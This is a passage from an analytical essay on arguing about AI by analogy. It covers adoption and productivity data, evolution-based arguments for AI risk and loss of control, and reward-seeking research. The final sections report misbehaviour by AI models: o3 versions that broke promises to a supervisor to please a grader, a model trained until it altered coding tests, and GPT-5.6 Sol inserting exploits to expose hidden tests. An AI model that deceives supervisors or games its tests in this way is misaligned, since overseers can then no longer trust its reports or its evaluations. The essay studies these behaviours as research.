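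Other critics accept the slow timetable but object to the word "normal". The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* suggests this one might be, because people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and it isn't clear where they would go if machines took over mental work too.

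A strong objection to using electricity as a guide to AI's long-run effect on jobs is that AI may leave displaced workers with much less other work to move into. Workers displaced by earlier machines found other jobs partly because there was so much the machines couldn't do. That would no longer be true of mental work if AI eventually did nearly all of it, however long that took.

### "AI is different"

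People who argue that AI is dangerous or will spread quickly often answer historical comparisons by saying that AI is different. This answer is too easy, because it can dismiss any precedent. If someone points out that laws slowed an earlier technology, or that factories took decades to reorganize, they can reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around the laws or reorganize the factories faster. That system doesn't exist yet and nobody has specified it in detail, so people can assume it has whatever ability their argument needs. Slow progress with today's AI doesn't count against the claim either, since the claim is about something more powerful.

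The claim that AI is different needs its own evidence. Someone who makes it should say which cause of delay AI removes and what we would expect to see if that were true, so that the claim can be tested. For example, if AI can work out how to reorganize a firm, then firms that use it heavily should be reorganizing within months, and competitors that don't should be losing business to them.

The most important case is self-improvement, because an AI that helps build a better AI could greatly shorten the first of the four stages. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that the later stages wouldn't speed up in the same way, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new things. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but they make a large concession in a footnote, where they admit that their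 whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a more capable successor.

Their own view is also hard to test. They say that many readers see their thesis as "almost tautological", and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. This is consistent, because the thesis is about how fast AI affects society, not how fast it improves. Rapid effects across the economy would count against it, but it is a forecast about decades, so almost any news about models over many years would be compatible with it.

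The precedents would also be limited evidence even if AI were quite an ordinary technology. Electricity could never have done a lawyer's or a scientist's job, so its history gives no reason to think that AI won't. History is a better guide to how quickly organizations change than to what a new machine will be able to do. Even to predict the pace of change, a forecaster has to decide whether to compare AI with all general-purpose technologies or only with the few that spread as software, which is the reference-class problem again.

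### Four years after ChatGPT

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies in history. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by September 2026, according to NDTV, 1.2 billion people were using it every week. Electric motors spread much more slowly at first. Late in 1886, three years after a motor first drove factory machinery, there were 250 of Frank Sprague's pioneering motors across the United States.

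The figure of 1.2 billion users shows that a company can get AI to people very quickly. Anyone who took the timetable of electrification literally would have been badly wrong about this stage. Narayanan and Kapoor don't take it literally, and they warn that "deployment is not diffusion". They care about how long people use AI and what they use it for, which the number of users doesn't measure.

More detailed figures suggest most use is still shallow. OpenAI also reported more than 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and its programming tool Codex, according to the Chinese technology outlet 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). That is about 3 percent of ChatGPT's total, though many people also use the ordinary chatbot for work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent of people in the United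 States said in May 2026 that they used generative AI for work or personally.

Firms are further behind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, in which 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business. The share is 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. These firms resemble the factories that had bought a motor but kept the shafts. The survey can't show how long they will stay that way, and it predates the models of late 2026.

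American productivity has grown too slowly to support the bolder prediction that AI would transform the economy within a few years. According to The Tribune, output per hour in American business was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Growth fell from 3.2 percent in 2024 to 2.3 percent in 2025, according to revised figures in the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

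These figures are evidence against predictions of a jump by now. They are much weaker evidence that AI will follow the path of electricity, because the two main views predict roughly the same figures for this period. If we count from ChatGPT's release, the end of 2026 corresponds to about 1887 for electricity, when nobody could have found the effect of motors in national statistics. Many people who expect very rapid change expect it only after AI has taken over most AI research.

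A real effect could also still be too small to see. Narayanan's conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an estimate that AI assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI made 3.5 percent of hours 30 percent more productive (the 30 percent is an invented figure), output per hour across the economy would be about 1 percent higher than without AI. Spread over three years, that would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which is less than the change from 2024 to 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Q2 Productivity and Costs Release* (2026) lists several possible explanations for the recent growth, including a better allocation of workers, so AI's contribution is unknown.

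### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI might be different comes from the companies that make it. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. Claude also runs experiments and processes training data for its successors.

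This shows that an organization can change how it does its central task in less than two years, while most factory owners took decades. It also shows that AI plays a substantial part in building better AI, which the electric motor couldn't do for itself. Both points count in favor of the claim that AI is different.

The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret, however. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or report how much of the code goes into use without human changes. A forty-fivefold increase in code also doesn't imply an equal increase in progress. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but that depends on demand for AI as well as on staff productivity. Anthropic's workforce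 grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so the company still needs people.

Anthropic is also an unusual firm, because it employs many of the people who understand Claude best and can change Claude when something doesn't work. General Electric was in a similar position during electrification. Devine thinks its own plant in Schenectady, which had 43 motors by early 1892, was probably the first large factory to drive its machines in groups. General Electric's salesmen undoubtedly made good use of the example, just as Anthropic's figures help to sell its programming tools. But the big rise in manufacturing productivity was still almost three decades away, so General Electric's experience was a poor guide to how soon other firms would benefit.

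The comparison with General Electric doesn't cover AI's ability to improve itself, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic has long-term commitments to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, so it still depends heavily on chips and power stations, which Claude can't produce by writing code. But Infobae reports that, according to the filing, Claude's work has also led to advances that let Anthropic train and run models on less hardware. If so, AI is already easing one of the external limits on its own improvement.

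In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organizational change to set the pace, but they call for more evidence on self-improvement and on how AI spreads. Anthropic could supply some of the evidence on self-improvement by publishing how much time, labor and computing each new Claude takes to build. To study how AI spreads, researchers will have to find out whether firms that don't make AI but used it for a few tasks in early 2026 have since reorganized around it.

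## Arguing about AI risk by comparison with evolution and animals

Electric motors, bombs and power stations have no goals, so their history can't show what happens when people build something that pursues the wrong ones. Nobody can test the AI systems that worry people most, because they don't exist yet. Writers on AI risk have therefore compared AI with animals and people, which do have goals.

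In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, one character says he keeps bringing up human evolution because it is our only example of an outside selection process producing a general intelligence. One example is a very small reference class, but he thinks AI companies are following the same path.

### Squirrels and sweeteners

An AI model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A procedure called gradient descent nudges each one in whatever direction improves the model's performance on its training tasks. After enough repetitions, the model does these tasks well, even though nobody specified how it should do them.

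Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, argue that natural selection worked in a similar way to AI training, with worrying results. The comparison is central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it.

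*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, begins with squirrels. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread, although squirrels probably have no idea what it is for. A squirrel that hid nuts only as part of a plan to pass on its genes might well hide them better, since a few studies suggest that squirrels lose more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide. But such a plan requires a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they could evolve one.

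Human tastes developed in much the same way. Sweet food was usually nourishing, and well-nourished people had more surviving children, so people evolved a liking for sweetness rather than a desire for nutrition or descendants. People later invented cookies, artificial sweeteners and contraception. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that better technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a big one. He expects something similar to happen with AI systems that are helpful today.

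| | Human evolution (source) | Training an AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Natural selection favors genes that lead to more surviving offspring. | Gradient descent favors parameters that lead to better scores. |
| Early result | People behave in ways that leave many descendants. | The model behaves in ways its trainers reward. |
| What changes | People gain new technology. | The AI gains new abilities and more freedom. |
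| Projected feature | People pursue other things, sometimes at the expense of reproduction. | The AI pursues other things, perhaps at our expense. |

The argument depends on a causal relation in the source case, evolution. Natural selection acts on what creatures do, whatever their reasons for doing it. A motive that produces the right behavior in familiar conditions can therefore spread, yet produce very different behavior when conditions change. Gradient descent also responds to a model's performance, so the same relation plausibly holds for AI.

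Soares and Yudkowsky think flattery is an early example. Training often rewarded chatbots for flattering people, and some later flattered users who were losing touch with reality. Users' approval in training is equally consistent with a chatbot learning to "help people" and learning to "make people say you are helpful."

So far this supports only the modest conclusion that training a system to do one thing *can* produce a system that wants another. Humans are an example. The claim in the book's title is much stronger. It also requires that the AI's goals differ from ours enough to be deadly, and that its makers miss the problem or fail to fix it. Soares and Yudkowsky argue for these points separately, partly by claiming that some faults would appear only once an AI had become much more capable.

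Katja Grace, who wrote the study of Szilárd, doubts that the goals would differ so much. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that an AI's values don't have to match ours exactly, so the important question is how close they will come. People's values differ too, and a future shaped by someone else's values need not be a disaster. She points out that AI has learned to draw realistic human faces, almost never leaving out the nose, and that it might learn values about as well.

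But a program that draws faces only has to learn what they look like. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website, notes that a model doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. A model could likewise learn exactly what people value without sharing those values. Grace accepts that if training accidentally produced a model that only pretended to share our goals, its real goals could be almost anything.

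The sweetener example also supports the argument less than it seems to. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that where food is plentiful, too much sugar harms health and fertility, so a sweetener like sucralose brings people closer to what natural selection favored. Eating sucralose also doesn't distract people from having children. Contraception is a better example, although many people who use it also want children at some point.

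### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) rejects the whole comparison. The evolution argument treats humanity as a single system that adapted to the ancestral environment and then moved into the modern one. Pope replies that no such system exists. Genes build a brain that is ready to learn, and each brain then learns from its own experience. An ancient hunter and a modern office worker are two systems of the same design, trained separately on different data. We should expect them to behave differently, and the difference is little evidence of how a single trained AI will behave after release.

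Pope also points out that evolution works on two levels. If a brain makes two small adjustments every second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. The brain's adjustments follow its own signals, such as pleasure and surprise, none of which measures how many descendants a person will have. Pope thinks people's indifference to genetic fitness is the predictable result. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the AI itself. No sensible company would add an unsupervised learning process that took a billion steps for each one the company controlled.

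Pope uses the same figures against a related prediction, known as the sharp left turn. People who make it expect AI's abilities to leap ahead suddenly and leave safety methods behind, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything evolution had produced before. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. If people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, that is still equivalent to about 120,000 adjustments per generation, compared with natural selection's one. Before culture, nearly all this learning died with the learner. AI training doesn't waste learning on anything like that scale, so AI can't leap ahead in the same way. (Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly by doing AI research, but that is a different mechanism.)

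Pope imagines carmakers who fear that their cars will explode because another firm's did. That firm had used landmines as hubcaps, so the explosions are no evidence that ordinary cars will explode. Pope uses this analogy to point out what Bartha would call a critical difference.

Defenders of the evolution argument reply that Pope defines "training" in a way that suits his conclusion. A modern person's genes still come from the ancestral environment. Newborns like sweet tastes before they have learned anything about food, so at least one human preference was shaped in one environment and now operates in another. Defenders also think the landmine standard is too strict, because almost every historical case differs from AI in its mechanism and very few would be worth citing.

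Many of them add that evolution only illustrates their underlying argument, which is that good performance in training doesn't reveal what produces it. That would be true even if no animal had ever evolved. This seems right, but it makes evolution much less important to the case. One example of a process producing unexpected goals can't show how often training will do so, or how bad the results will be.

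Soares and Yudkowsky agree that gradient descent and natural selection are very different, but they argue on their website that the differences are further bad news. The human genome has about 3 billion bases at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, so natural selection had to build brains from fairly short instructions. Producing people who really are honest may have been simpler than encoding a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Gradient descent sets billions of parameters directly, so it has room for such a guide. This conjecture is reasonable, but if both the similarities to evolution and the differences are reasons to worry, we can't use the comparison to work out what a safe training process would look like.

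### Why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett criticized a long list of comparisons people had used for AI, including aliens, the sorcerer's apprentice and an engineered virus. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, had used the example of raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear off your face when it grows up, however well you treat it. Barnett asked why she had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been just as valid, and he suspected that the dog would have undermined her point.

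Barnett agreed that the chimpanzee example shows a well-raised creature *could* be dangerous, but it doesn't show that this is likely. His main worry was that such comparisons give people a vivid and specific picture of how AI will behave, even though nobody has a credible model to support it.

Chimpanzees and golden retrievers are not much use as evidence about AI until someone explains why they behave as they do. An adult chimpanzee is dangerous because a kind upbringing doesn't remove its inherited temperament. A golden retriever is usually safe because breeders chose gentle dogs as parents for many generations. Training an AI resembles breeding in one respect, since developers can see how a model behaves and change it accordingly. They can also test it in many invented situations and look inside it for signs of what it is doing. But breeders have never produced a dog more intelligent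 than themselves, and developers can't safely find out what a model would do with the power to overrule them by giving it that power.

Some comparisons put humans in the position of the AI. Gorillas are stronger than people but now depend on our goodwill, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that we could end up depending on AI in the same way. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Soares and Yudkowsky can't explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve our aims better. But humans have also wiped out many species without meaning to, so our treatment of animals doesn't clearly support either view.

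In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich question a different argument from evolution, Dan Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and therefore acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. They ask why a machine should want to dominate anyone if natural selection didn't make it. Natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, so neither can show what a mind it didn't shape would want.

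Barnett thought analogies could explain an idea or convey a picture, as long as nobody mistook this for an argument. They could also provide a base rate if someone collected all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones. For anything else, he wanted detailed arguments about AI itself. He expected AI systems to join society gradually, do work designed for humans and befriend hundreds of millions of people. He also expected developers to test and shape them, and regulation to increase greatly. He offered this as a picture for readers to compare with the analogies and said it was not an argument, but he also called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends.

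His critics replied that extrapolation relies on comparison too. Anyone who extends a trend assumes that later AI will resemble present AI in whatever has kept the trend going. The critics also noticed that Barnett's systems, "born" into a society that shapes them, sound a lot like children. Readers may find the picture reassuring because most children don't turn against their parents.

One critic suggested presenting analogies in pairs. Someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee would also give a plausible rival, such as the golden retriever, and explain why AI is more like one than the other. Philo did something similar when he answered Cleanthes by pointing out that the world is also like a plant. This is good advice because a pair of analogies can turn a dispute over which comparison fits into a question that researchers can investigate. Here, they could ask whether training changes a model's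 goals or only its behavior when it expects to be graded.

### Does the model care about the grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model trained this way might try to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, much as a squirrel with an urge and a squirrel with a plan would both hide nuts.

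To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They used a language model to write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in code, while users prefer a longer one. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then:

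gap = (rate of compact code when the grader wants it) − (rate of compact code when users want it)

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap. The documents had to include an opposing preference because a model given only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it. The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but a capable model may disbelieve this or recognize it as a test.

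They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether against users, OpenAI's leadership or a made-up European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, how strongly the models favored one over the other changed much less. So the models had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

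The team also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to complete its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise, with about 300 trials behind each percentage:

| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
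| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

In one example the researchers chose, the late version recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would reject code that failed the tests, so it made the promise while planning to break it. The middle row of figures also shows how an evaluation could mislead. Someone who had tested only models that thought honesty would be rewarded would have concluded that training had made o3 more honest.

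The method also worked on models that others had trained. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, had rewarded an open OpenAI model for passing coding tests until it learned to cheat by altering the tests. The trained model's average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The same kind of training raised the gap for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, only from 2 points to 15.

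Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run of o3, mostly with short programming tasks. The increase was clear on some tests but doubtful on others. Safety training might have reduced the increase, but the researchers worry that it could instead teach a reward-seeking model more about what graders reward without changing the model's goal.

The results support the central claim of the evolution argument without relying on evolution. Training produced a model that partly pursued something its developers didn't intend, and ordinary tests would not have revealed this. Pope's objection hardly applies, because both copies came from the same training run and differed only in the text they were later given about the grader and its rivals.

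But o3 didn't go wrong in the way that humans supposedly did. Natural selection has no intentions, so human evolution has no gap between what the process rewards and what a designer wanted. In AI training the two differ, and the late version of o3 had moved toward what the process rewards. The human equivalent would be someone who cares about leaving as many descendants as possible, and people did not become like that. A forecaster who relied on evolution would have expected o3 to acquire tastes that merely happened to go with high scores, much as people acquired a taste for sugar.

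It may have acquired some of those as well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could plausibly produce several motives close to reward-seeking, and that their risks differ. Developers need to know which of these motives they are dealing with, and they won't learn that from studying squirrels.

### From present models to later ones

Using o3 to predict the AI of the 2030s is still an argument from analogy, with present models as the source and later ones as the target. Present models are a much closer source than any animal, because companies will probably build later models with related methods. Researchers can also experiment on present models. The connection between training and attention to the grader plausibly carries over to later models, since such attention is useful under almost any grading scheme and more training of this kind should therefore encourage it.

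An analogy with a closely similar case can mislead too. In 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky thought that language models were shallow compared with humans. They explained this partly by the design of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had 126 layers of about four steps each and so could take only about 500 steps in a row before producing its next piece of text. By August 2025, according to their website, calling models shallow was much harder to defend. Newer models could take many more steps by writing out long chains of reasoning and building on them, so the limit on Llama, though real, was a poor guide to them.

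Højmark and colleagues' own method may stop working for a similar reason. They aren't sure it will be reliable on models capable enough to notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

As with dumb holes and black holes, repeating the experiment on o3 a thousand times would not show that later models work the same way. But researchers will eventually be able to test later models, so they can predict the size of the gap in the next training run and then measure it. After several generations they would know how accurate such predictions are, as pharmacologists do for tests on animals. Anyone who expects the pattern to break because future AI is different should say what will break it. However, people might not get a second chance if a prediction failed for an AI that was able to take control.

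Part of what Barnett predicted in 2024 has come true quickly, with ChatGPT alone reaching 1.2 billion weekly users. But he also expected developers to determine their systems' behavior directly through engineering. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported on its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model had put exploits into its trial submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested with the same setup.

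Comparing AI to a chimpanzee or a golden retriever would not have led anyone to expect that. The late version of o3 is a better guide, although GPT-5.6 Sol is a different model. A model can also cheat on tests out of a narrow habit, without caring about graders in general. Barnett did say that plenty could go wrong, but he gave no dates or probabilities, so his picture is almost as hard to check against events as the analogies he criticized.
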